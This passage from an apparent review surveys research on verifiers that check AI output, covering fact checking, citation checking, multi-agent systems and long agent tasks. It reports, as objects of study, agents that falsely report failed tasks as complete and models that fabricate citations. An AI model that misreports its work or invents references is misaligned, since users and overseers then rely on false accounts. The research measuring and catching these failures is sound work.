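| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
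| Success per token, relative to one agent | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Error amplification in traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

A single agent and the central system succeeded about equally often, but the central system had only a third as much success per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. By the rule in *PACE*, the losses on planning are convincing because the multi-agent systems did worse with at least as much compute. The gain on financial analysis might not hold at equal compute, since a single agent with three times the tokens might have searched more widely.

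The error factors in the last row of the table estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the execution records. They don't count failed tasks. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents and 4.4 with central coordination. This difference has attracted attention as evidence for checking, and Kim and colleagues attribute it to the orchestrator catching mistakes before it combines the results.

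The difference in failure rates was far smaller. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and a single agent failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The central system failed at almost the same rate as the single agent. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once the regression controlled for the other measures of coordination.

The two factors also don't isolate the effect of a verifier. The orchestrator divided the task, checked the results and combined them, while the independent system only joined its agents' outputs. Even a majority vote might have removed some of the errors that got through.

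A smaller test on web research varied the abilities of the models under central coordination. In all three model families, strong workers with a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers with a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator over strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when every model was strong. If the orchestrator's checking had been the main source of success, a stronger orchestrator should have helped more. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to keep the same division of work and remove only the orchestrator's power to reject a result.

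## Checking facts in open domains

Verifiers did little to improve factual recall in the selection experiments, partly because a second model without new evidence can rely only on what it learned in training. A fact checker therefore has to search for evidence first, and its verdict can be no more reliable than the evidence it finds.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave the task its standard form in *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by restating or altering sentences from Wikipedia. In a separate round, annotators who didn't know the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, a system must also return the sentences that justify its answer. Thorne and colleagues' first system chose the correct label for 50.9% of claims, but for only 31.9% when it also had to find the right evidence.

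Most of FEVER doesn't test multi-step reasoning. According to *CFEVER* (2024), 87% of the claims need only one Wikipedia page.

### One claim, different evidence

Checking the FEVER claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires two pages. One places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another lists that county as the most populous. Suppose a generator, answering from memory, writes that the riots took place in Los Angeles County, that no American county has more people, and that the claim is therefore true. A verifier is then instructed to check these steps using only the passages that a search has returned.

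If the search finds only the page about the riots, the first step has support and the second has none. A verifier that rejects unsupported steps will reject the second step even though it is true and neither model made a reasoning error. The verifier's passages lacked information that the generator had, and another search would resolve the disagreement.

A retrieved passage can also lead the verifier to accept a false step. Police officers beat Rodney King in 1991, and the riots followed in 1992. Suppose the generator writes that the riots happened in 1991. A search for "1991 Rodney King riots" will favour pages that contain those words, including any that make the same mistake. The verifier then finds a matching sentence and accepts the step. In this case it would have done better to rely on what it learned in training.

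Two checkers reading the same passages may disagree about how much evidence is enough. If a passage gives the county's population as about ten million but doesn't rank it, a lenient checker might accept the second step, while a strict one would ask for the ranking. Thorne and colleagues faced a similar question with the claim that Shakira is Canadian, where the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. The FEVER guidelines recommended "not enough information", because a person can have two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to add their own knowledge. Many people would instead call the claim refuted, and a verifier that did so would be wrong under FEVER's rules, even though Shakira is not Canadian.

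The evidence in the answer key is also incomplete. Annotators, advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim, found 72% of the evidence that experts found without a suggested time limit. A system can therefore lose credit for returning good evidence that the annotators missed.

### Unsupported steps that are true

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 chains of thought by GPT-3 and two Google models, with human labels on all 3,360 steps. The annotators judged facts and logic separately. In one example, a model writes that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is valid.

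Unsupported facts were far more common than invalid inferences. In 77.3% of the chains, at least one step was not fully supported by the Wikipedia paragraphs that a search had returned, while 18.5% contained an invalid inference. But when Jacovi and colleagues investigated 40 of the unsupported steps, they found that 21 were correct. For 13 of the 21, the search had found relevant paragraphs, but the reader needed further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another six, the paragraphs were irrelevant. A verifier that treated missing support as proof of error would have been wrong about half the time on this small sample.

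The verifiers had more trouble judging logic than checking evidence. The best score was 88.4 out of 100 for deciding whether a paragraph supported a step, and 77.6 for judging inferences. The prompted models tended to call inferences valid. When they judged each step separately and the researchers combined the verdicts, GPT-3's score on whole chains rose from 35.6 to 71.9, and that of PaLM 2, a Google model, rose from 61.9 to 76.4. However, this method needed many more model calls, and all these models are now old.

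People also found the labels difficult. Jacovi and colleagues set aside another 224 chains, 18% of the total, because each had at least one step for which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label. For factual steps, annotators disagreed most often because they were unsure how much world knowledge to apply and where the boundaries between labels were.

### Checking each step against passages

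Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) built *SAFE*, a system in which a verifier checks each step before the generator writes the next. It is unrelated to Google's factuality evaluator of the same name. The generator receives a question and ten passages, including all those needed for the answer. In each step it may take one fact from one passage, draw one inference from earlier steps, or give its final answer. The verifier reads the question, the passages and the steps so far. If it finds an error, it returns the type of error, an explanation and advice on what to do instead. The generator can then retry up to three times.

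One question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. Both are in Canada, but one of the ten passages describes a different place called Eden, in New York State. The generator placed Lake Eden in New York and accepted the mistake when it checked its own step. SAFE's verifier directed the generator to use the passage that places the lake in Alberta.

Kwon and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters as generators. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets whose questions require linking facts from several passages. These are the average accuracies:

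| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 80.8% | 85.5% | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| Self-verification | 78.6% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| SAFE's external verifier | 90.8% | 90.3% | 75.6% | 85.6% |

The external verifier raised accuracy for every generator on every dataset. It helped most on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three, where errors can build up over more steps.

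Self-verification sometimes led a generator away from the question. One question was about the population in 1900 of Arizona's second-largest city, which is Tucson. The passages contained the answer, 7,531, but the generator's own feedback directed it to Phoenix. The passages had no figure for Phoenix, so the feedback directed the generator to use outside sources, and the generator answered 10,611.

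The size of the loss from self-verification is uncertain because the results for Llama-3.1-8B conflict. In the main results, self-verification raised Llama's accuracy from 66.6% to 74.3% but lowered the other four generators' accuracy by about 3 to 6 points. When a different language model graded the outputs, self-verification lowered Llama's accuracy from 63.8% to 56.2%. In a smaller test, it lowered Llama's accuracy by nearly 10 points. The external verifier performed much better in all three evaluations.

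SAFE processed about 48,000 tokens per question, and the verifier accounted for 70% of them. Most of this was the same text reread at every step, so storing earlier computations removed 89% of the work. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare SAFE with a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

### What the training contributed

SAFE's verifier had an advantage over the generators because it was trained on steps similar to those it checked. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned it from Qwen3-8B on 11,515 steps from the training portions of the same three datasets. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, helped write these examples. Some were correct steps along a known path to the answer, and others contained deliberate errors with explanations and corrections.

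Qwen3-8B scored 80.6% alone. Checking its own steps lowered this to 77.5%, while checks by the fine-tuned version raised it to 86.3%. Both checkers started from the same base model, so the 8.8-point difference between them probably comes mostly from the fine-tuning. The researchers didn't test an external verifier without this training or a generator trained on the same examples, so their results don't show what a separate model adds by itself.

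The choice of training examples also had a large effect. The generators averaged 82.7% with the first version of the verifier, which was trained only on deliberate errors. Kwon and colleagues then added 848 examples of mistakes that this version handled badly, which raised the average to 85.6%. In a test with three generators, they had the weaker gpt-oss-20b write the training examples instead of gpt-oss-120b. The generators kept 57 to 74% of the improvement, so the benefit depended only partly on using the stronger model.

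Besides judging, the verifier gives advice, which can include the correct fact, as in the Lake Eden example, and what the generator should look for next. When Kwon and colleagues removed the advice and left only the explanation of each error, three generators kept about half to two thirds of their gains.

All five generators scored between 84% and 86% with the verifier, although their unaided scores ranged from 67% to 81%. Kwon and colleagues take the narrow range as a sign that the gains don't depend on a particular generator. But the verifier may have been solving much of the problem itself, in which case its own ability limited the scores. Testing the fine-tuned verifier alone on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

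The choice of test questions may also have favoured SAFE. Before the test, the researchers removed 3 to 14% of each dataset's questions because an automated check found no complete path from the passages to the answer. One removed question was about where a film's composer had died, but the passages gave only the year of his death. A fact checker working from search results will often encounter such gaps.

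### Smaller gains with stronger generators

Kwon and colleagues also paired the verifier with two stronger generators, using 100 questions from each dataset:

| Generator | Checking | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 94% | 90% | 71% | 85.0% |
| | Self-verification | 91% | 86% | 71% | 82.7% |
| | SAFE | 94% | 94% | 76% | 88.0% |
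| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 85% | 93% | 82% | 86.7% |
| | Self-verification | 92% | 87% | 74% | 84.3% |
| | SAFE | 97% | 93% | 80% | 90.0% |

The average gains over no verification were 3.0 and 3.3 points, or nine and ten questions out of 300. GPT-5.4 mini's entire gain came from 2WikiMultihopQA, and on MuSiQue it answered two fewer questions correctly with the verifier than without it. A larger test would be needed to tell whether an 8-billion-parameter verifier still helps such models on the hardest questions.

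### Searching for a missing passage

In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one of the necessary passages from each question. They trained the verifier to recognize when evidence was missing and write a search query for it. Three generators averaged 44.9% with the incomplete passages and 85.8% when they also received the top three passages from the verifier's search.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from new evidence. The experiment didn't test whether the generator could have written an equally good query, so Kamoi and colleagues' objection to giving only the checking stage access to search applies here too. The researchers also removed a passage every time, so the result doesn't show how often the verifier would search unnecessarily. Still, the experiment demonstrates a good response to the first problem in the Rodney King example. When a step has no support, the verifier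 can trigger another search instead of rejecting the step.

### One model or several agents

Stănescu and colleagues' experiment included only 15 fact-checking prompts, too few to show whether several agents check facts better than one. In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025) ran a larger comparison, with 100 claims from each of three datasets. In their system, one agent divides the claim into parts, a second writes search questions, a third finds evidence, and a fourth gives the verdict. They compared this system with a single model that wrote a chain of thought and had no access to search.

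They reported macro F1, which combines performance on true and false claims into a score between 0 and 1. These are averages over their seven groups of claims:

| Main model | Chain of thought, no search | Four agents with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.51 | 0.34 |

With Llama-3.2-1B, the four agents did little better than a system that gives every claim the same label, which would score about 0.33 if half the claims were true. A model this small apparently couldn't carry out the separate roles.

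The gain with GPT-4o-mini may come from the evidence rather than the number of agents. Search alone doesn't explain it, because a single GPT-4o-mini with a search engine also averaged 0.54. But the four-agent system read whole web pages, excluded sites with poor reputations, and used a different model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to pick out the relevant passages. The gain also depended on asking enough search questions. The system scored 0.770 on scientific claims with three questions for each part of a claim, but 0.462 with one, well below the 0.634 of chain of thought without search.

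*Tool-MAD*, by Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), describes a system in which two agents debate a claim. One searches an index of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the web. After each round, each agent reads the other's answer and can write a new query. If they still disagree after the last round, a judge decides. This system was up to 5.5% more accurate than a debate in which the agents collected all their evidence beforehand.

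The debate can end early only if the agents agree and each answer scores well on two automatic checks. One measures whether the answer follows from the documents the agent retrieved. It would not detect a mistake in those documents, such as a page that gives the wrong year for the riots.

Other recent work divides fact checking into stages and tests how well one model can handle all of them. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) has the same model break up a claim, gather evidence and reach a verdict. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) trains a single model on the whole sequence, whereas earlier systems assigned the stages to separate components.

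Few studies vary which model checks which generator while keeping the evidence fixed. Kwon and colleagues tried seven generators but always used the same kind of trained verifier, and Trinh and colleagues used the same model for nearly every role. Findings on how to pair verifiers with generators therefore come mainly from experiments without retrieval, such as Lu and colleagues' comparison of 37 models.

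### When rejecting evidence makes answers worse

A verifier can also check the evidence before the generator uses it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, using agents that searched a small collection of Wikipedia passages. They first measured how much the agents depended on their search results. Under one condition the search returned faithful results, under another it returned nothing, and under a third it returned passages about the wrong subject. The HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of the answer match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the FEVER scores are percentages of correct labels:

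| Test and model | Faithful results | No results | Wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

Wrong passages were far worse than none, even for GPT-4o, which could answer many of the questions from memory. The agents could recover if later searches worked normally. Qwen scored 39.1 when only its first search returned misleading evidence.

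The researchers then mixed faithful and wrong results and added a simple check. For every query, the system drew two results and compared their words. If the two were similar enough, the agent received the passage, and otherwise it received a message that the search had found nothing. This is a fixed rule rather than a second model, but it shows what can happen when a checker rejects evidence. The table gives the change in the HotpotQA score:

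| Share of wrong results | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

In the runs with Qwen, the gain was probably limited because the check rejected good passages. It never accepted a wrong one. Two draws match reliably only if both are faithful, which would happen 49%, 25% and 9% of the time at the three levels. The check accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of results, close to those rates. If this explanation is correct, the check discarded about 70% of the good passages at the highest level, along with all the bad ones.

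How much harm it does to lose a good passage depends on how well the agent can answer without it. Qwen scored 22.3 from memory and Llama only 2.9, so Llama depended almost entirely on the passages. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split within Qwen's results. With half of the search results wrong, the check raised Qwen's success rate by 26.7 points on the 60 questions that Qwen could answer without evidence. On the other 240, the rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. The split was less clear with other measures of what Qwen knew, and the results did not consistently meet the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

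Under this check, a rejection means only that the agent has no evidence. When SAFE's verifier finds a gap, it writes a new query, so the generator relies much less on its memory.

### Whether the verdict depends on the evidence

A verifier could reach the right verdict without using the passages, because a claim's wording may reveal its label. For example, if negated claims are usually false, a model can learn to reject them. During trials for FEVER, many annotators altered claims simply by adding "not", and Thorne and colleagues redesigned the annotation screen to discourage this.

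One test for this is to keep the claim the same and swap the evidence so that the correct label changes. A verifier that relies on the claim's wording will give the same verdict. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) ran this test on FEVER claims in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, using GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and an even smaller model they trained from scratch. Each model wrote a label for the claim, and the researchers also trained a classifier to predict the label from the model's internal representation of part of the text.

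When the classifier used only GPT-2's representation of the evidence, it followed the new evidence in about 46% of cases and kept the original label in about 23%. It was only 44% accurate on ordinary claims, although the labels this version of GPT-2 wrote were about 81% accurate. Classifiers that could use the representation of the claim were about 84% accurate but more likely to keep the original label after a swap. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that part of this higher accuracy comes from the claim's wording.

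Their smaller model complicates that conclusion. A classifier that used its representation of the whole text was 99.0% accurate and followed the swapped evidence 97.2% of the time. The claim's wording can't explain this, because it was the same before and after the swap. The result with evidence alone may be poor simply because these models process text from left to right. If the evidence comes before the claim, the model represents the evidence before it has processed the claim.

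These results therefore show little about current verifiers, but the same test would be easy to run on them. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that at least some newer models have the opposite problem of relying on evidence they should ignore. GPT-4o's score fell from 52.7 with no passages to 2.8 with the wrong ones, so it clearly used the passages.

### Checking citations

Fabricated citations get past human reviewers, even though citations should be among the easiest facts to check because public databases list most academic papers. GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text, found fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested automated citation checkers on *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of 2,526 references. Some are real, some contain altered details, and others describe papers that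 don't exist.

In the table below, flagging a reference counts as rejecting it. The last two columns apply each checker's rates to 1,000 references of which 20 are false, since Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share:

| Checker | Error recall | False rejection rate | False references flagged | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 18 | 158 |
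| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 17 | 403 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 19 | 468 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 18 | 688 |
| Rule-based tool, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 20 | 36 |

An editor using GPT-5.1 would have to examine 420 flagged references to find 17 false ones. With Sonnet 4.6, about nine out of ten flags would still be mistaken. False references are so rare that even a moderate false rejection rate produces far more mistaken flags than correct ones.

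Many false alarms involved papers too new to be in the model's training data. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the real papers in the main test, which mostly date from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. It seems to have treated an unfamiliar title as a sign of fabrication. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data is more recent, flagged 12.0% and 7.3% of the newer papers. They may be less likely to flag unfamiliar titles, or their training data may have included these papers.

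Database searches did not solve this problem. Kim and colleagues let some models make up to five searches for each reference. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database covers only part of the literature. This is the same mistake as rejecting the Rodney King claim because the search missed a page. Access to a lookup tool more than tripled Sonnet 4.6's false rejection rate.

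Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or a record contradicts it, and sending uncertain cases to a person. They also tested a two-stage system, in which a rule-based tool compares each reference with the databases and a language model examines only the references the tool can't settle. This system had the best results in the table, but they developed the rule-based tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat its performance as an upper bound on what such a system would achieve elsewhere.

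The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucinated citation. Four of the benchmark's 14 error types involve a real paper with some incorrect details, such as the wrong conference. The two-stage system ranks above the rule-based tool alone if these count as hallucinations, but below it if flagging them counts as a false accusation. The definition matters to authors because ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, rejected submissions without review over confirmed hallucinations, and conferences have not yet agreed on what counts as one.

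## Checkers in long agent tasks

An agent that works for hours may produce several spreadsheets, a slide deck and a series of emails. Unlike a citation checker, which judges one short reference at a time, a verifier for this work has to figure out where the errors might be before it can check for them. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied verifiers on investment-banking tasks of this kind, which take a banker five hours on average. To judge one figure in a valuation, the verifier may have to open a spreadsheet, trace a formula across several tabs and recalculate the result from the source files.

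People find checking hard too. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a controlled study in which experts checked claims from deep-research reports, which agents compile from many sources. Working without assistance, the experts were right on only 60.8% of the claims with known answers.

Partial success is also common. Each banking task had between 67 and 128 pass-or-fail criteria, and the agents met about two thirds of them. A single verdict on the whole product gives little information about what is wrong with it. Someone still has to decide whether to release it, though, and a mistaken verdict can lead them to release a faulty report or hold back a sound one. Rejecting the agent's work doesn't undo a refund it has already issued or an order it has already cancelled.

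### Failures in recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied traces, the records of everything the agents in a system wrote and did. Six human experts examined runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks and developed a list of failure types. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 traces.

Three of the types concern verification, and together they made up 23.5% of the failures:

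| Failure | Meaning | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The system stops before it has met its goals | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The system skips some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The system checks its work but misses the problem | 9.1% |

For example, a verifier checks too little if it approves a chess program because the code compiles, without testing whether the program follows the rules of chess.

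These shares don't show how many failed tasks a verifier would fix. One trace can contain several failures, so fixing one may leave the task unsolved. Cemri and colleagues also found verification failures in runs that succeeded. But the benefit could also be larger than 23.5%, because a good verifier might catch errors that they counted under other headings, such as an agent ignoring part of its instructions. Adding a verifier to a system that has none also creates a new way to fail, because the verifier can make mistakes.

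Measuring a verifier's effect requires running the same tasks with and without it. The error amplification factors that Kim, Gu and colleagues calculated from traces can't replace this comparison. When Cemri and colleagues added a verifier to existing systems, the results were mixed.

A verifier can also find an error without changing the outcome. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later classification of failures, calls this "detection without consequence". Something similar happened in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the pipeline usually kept its old answer after a valid warning.

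### Blocking bad output and producing good output

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) compared harnesses on simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a kind of comparison that traces can't replace. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its plans and tools and checks whether it has finished. In each task, an agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database, for example to exchange a retail item or change an order. The benchmark has its own hidden test of whether the agent completed the task correctly.

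The verifier was the same model as the agent. It ran once, after the agent had finished, and read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters. It could not look at the database, and the agent got no chance to repair rejected work.

Even so, the verifier caught most of the failures. In 229 retail episodes, it rejected 83 of the 137 wrong ones (61%) and 16 of the 92 correct ones (17%). Its rejections reduced false passes, in which the system treats a failed task as complete, from 57.2% to 21.0% of all episodes.

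The verifier had no effect on how many tasks the agent completed correctly, because the agent had finished before the check began. The following table compares it with other additions to the harness. Success includes correct episodes that the verifier rejected:

| Addition | Task success | False passes | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 58.3% | 1.4 cents |
| Handwritten plan for each task | 48.1% | 50.2% | 1.4 cents |
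| Evaluation and repair | 36.2% | 57.0% | 2.7 cents |
| Final verifier | 40.2% | 21.0% | 1.6 cents |
| Plan, repair, verifier and other controls | 35.9% | 18.3% | 7.4 cents |

The difference between 37.9% and 40.2% reflects ordinary variation between separate sets of runs, and the final check can't have caused it. If a rejected episode counts as undelivered, the verifier lowered the share of episodes that delivered correct work to the user from 40.2% to about 33%.

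Unlike the verifier, which filtered the output, the plan improved it. In a separate experiment on planning, a plan raised success by 7.2 points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4) over the same number of shuffled words from the company's policy. Zhang, Xu and Chen have no record of what information whoever wrote the plans had, so an ordinary planner might help less. The row for evaluation and repair shows that giving the agent a chance to fix its work doesn't guarantee improvement.

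Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false pass does. The verifier prevented 83 false passes and withheld 16 correct results. If a withheld result is worth nothing, and ignoring the small cost of the check, the verifier is worth using when the harm from a false pass is at least 16/83, or about a fifth, of the benefit from a correct result. Zhang, Xu and Chen give full credit for correct results that the verifier withholds, which makes the verifier look somewhat better. By their measure, planning is worth more than verification unless false passes do a lot of harm.

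Both calculations assume that a rejection prevents the whole loss. In customer service, a rejection may only prevent someone from relying on a false report of success. If the agent refunded the wrong order, a person still has to find and reverse the refund.

In a smaller test on airline tasks, the verifier had the same error recall but a much higher false rejection rate. It rejected 25 of 41 wrong episodes (61%) and 7 of 17 correct ones (41%). The sample is too small to measure the false rejection rate precisely, but the result is a reason to retest a verifier before using it on a different kind of task.

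### One model comparing its own attempts

Filtering can improve the output if the system has another attempt to replace the rejected one. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model make ten attempts at each task and then used the same model to compare them. The tasks came from five benchmarks that require reports, spreadsheets, code and other files. As verifier, the model had the same tools as when it made the attempts and could read the source files, but it had no reference answers or grading criteria.

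They based their design on a comparison of individual claims across ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks. When all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. A majority vote would therefore keep every shared error and often reject the correct value when an attempt had produced it.

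VeriHarness divides the checking into two narrower jobs. One copy of the model looks for claims that conflict between attempts and searches for evidence to settle them. Another looks for errors in the claims all the attempts share and for requirements they all missed. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and plans any corrections.

In the paper's example, the task is to find a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final report. The first checker finds in the version history that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is correct. The second finds in the source's metadata that the currency is euros, but all three attempts give the amount in dollars. Choosing the third attempt could fix the amount, but only a revision could fix the currency.

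The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks, each of which has its own scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote of ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Verifier with the same tools, selection only | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Verifier with the same tools, selection and revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
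| VeriHarness, selection and revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Selection alone gained 4.4 points with Gemini and 4.1 with Claude, and adding revision raised the gains to 6.2 and 6.4. VeriHarness scored higher than the other selection methods on every benchmark with both models. A perfect selector would have gained 15.5 points with Gemini and 13.5 with Claude, so selection alone recovered less than a third of the possible improvement.

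This is the strongest evidence here that a verifier doesn't need different weights. Kamoi and colleagues' objection to giving only the checking stage access to evidence doesn't apply, because the generator could read the same files. In Ao and colleagues' terms, the verifier reduced the error that comes from using the available information badly.

A verifier with the same file access and tools but none of VeriHarness's procedures gained only about half as much from selection. The rest of the gain came from dividing up the work, from a library of checking instructions written by people, or from both. One instruction might be to check whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. These instructions add human knowledge about common mistakes, so the gain doesn't come entirely from the model.

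The division of work did matter. With Claude, the full system scored 56.1 when it checked both disagreements and shared claims, 54.3 when it checked only disagreements, and 52.6 when it checked only shared claims. Having one copy do both jobs in a single context lowered the score by 0.8 points.

Shared errors remained the main weakness. Selection gained only 0.6 points over the average attempt on the 154 tasks where all ten of Claude's attempts gave the same answer, compared with 6.1 points on the 262 tasks where they disagreed. The second checker never rejected a correct shared claim, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of these misses, it had checked an earlier, correct result and overlooked a mistake in a later step. A model with different training might check different steps, but Zhang, Han and colleagues didn't test one because they wanted to rule out gains from a stronger verifier.

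The checker can learn to check more thoroughly. In another experiment, the model read the grader's feedback on its failures in a set of practice tasks and wrote its own checking instructions. Compared with using no instructions, these raised Claude's score on unseen tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another. Some of the instructions included a warning that matching the other attempts doesn't prove a number is right. The model's weights didn't change, but the feedback was a form of training and depended on graders that had criteria for a correct result.

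All the methods in the table used the same ten attempts, so VeriHarness had no advantage in generation. It did use more compute for checking, which the main comparison doesn't control for. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for the ten attempts at each task. The method also needs tasks that an agent can safely repeat, such as drafting a report in separate copies of a workspace. It doesn't suit actions with real effects, such as refunding a customer.

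### Over-acceptance and over-rejection

A report may contain dozens of claims, so a verifier can be too lenient about some and too strict about others. Dücker and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 24 banking tasks. Two investment bankers independently judged whether the agent had met each of 2,464 criteria. They agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

The researchers then tested Gandalf, a verifier they had built, and three existing ones. Gandalf is an agent that opens the finished files and decides for itself which checks to run. The false acceptance and false rejection rates in the table are for individual criteria instead of whole answers. F1 combines precision and recall in detecting unmet criteria, with 1 as a perfect score:

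| Verifier | Model | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 7% | 0.864 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4 | 4% | 10% | 0.892 |
| Gandalf | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 16% | 0.849 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 10% | 0.702 |

Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol barely changed F1, and the difference could be due to chance. But the switch cut false acceptances by about four fifths and more than doubled false rejections. A developer who looked only at F1 would miss this change, which matters a great deal if a false acceptance releases bad work and a false rejection only triggers another review.

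Even a low false rejection rate is a problem if a report has to pass every criterion. A typical banking task had about 104 criteria, so at a false rejection rate of 7%, Gandalf would wrongly reject about seven of them in a perfect report. If those errors were independent, the report would pass all 104 less than once in a thousand attempts. A system that sent back every report with a rejected criterion would therefore keep requesting changes to correct work.

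The difference in accuracy between verifiers also depends on the evidence available to them. Dücker and colleagues ran a second test on 24 personal-assistant tasks, where many criteria depended on whether the agent had sent a message or created a calendar event. Archipelago, a verifier that reads text extracted from changed files, made errors on 21.8% of these criteria, compared with 5.3% for Gandalf. On the banking tasks, their error rates had been close, at 10.3% and 9.2%.

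Most of Archipelago's additional errors were false rejections. It marked about half of the met criteria as unmet, probably because it could not see everything the agent's tools had done and treated missing evidence as failure. AutoRubric, which reads the agent's record of tool calls but can't open the finished files, had an error rate of 7.6% on these tasks. It did worse on the banking tasks, at 11.1%, and had particular trouble with layout and accounting conventions. The verifiers also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to evidence.

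All four verifiers used criteria that experts had written, which a verifier in ordinary use would lack. Many of these criteria stated the expected value, for example that a figure should be within 5% of $102.1 billion, so the verifiers sometimes had the correct answer to check against. Without such criteria, they would probably make more errors.

Checking can also cost more than doing the work. The agents' attempts at all 24 banking tasks cost $14.36. One round of checking with Gemini 3 Flash cost $9.81 using Gandalf and $80.92 using AutoRubric, which reread the agent's full record for every criterion.

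### Finding errors in policy papers

Research papers are also long and take great effort to check. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested models on economics papers that estimate the effects of public policies. Their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers, too many for people to review by hand. They classified the errors such papers can contain and measured how often different models found them.

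The share of errors that models found rose quickly. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Over the past year, the lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90.

The 99% figure comes from papers with a single error. Recall was lower when a paper contained several errors, as bad papers often do. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to identify which papers no longer needed a human reviewer.

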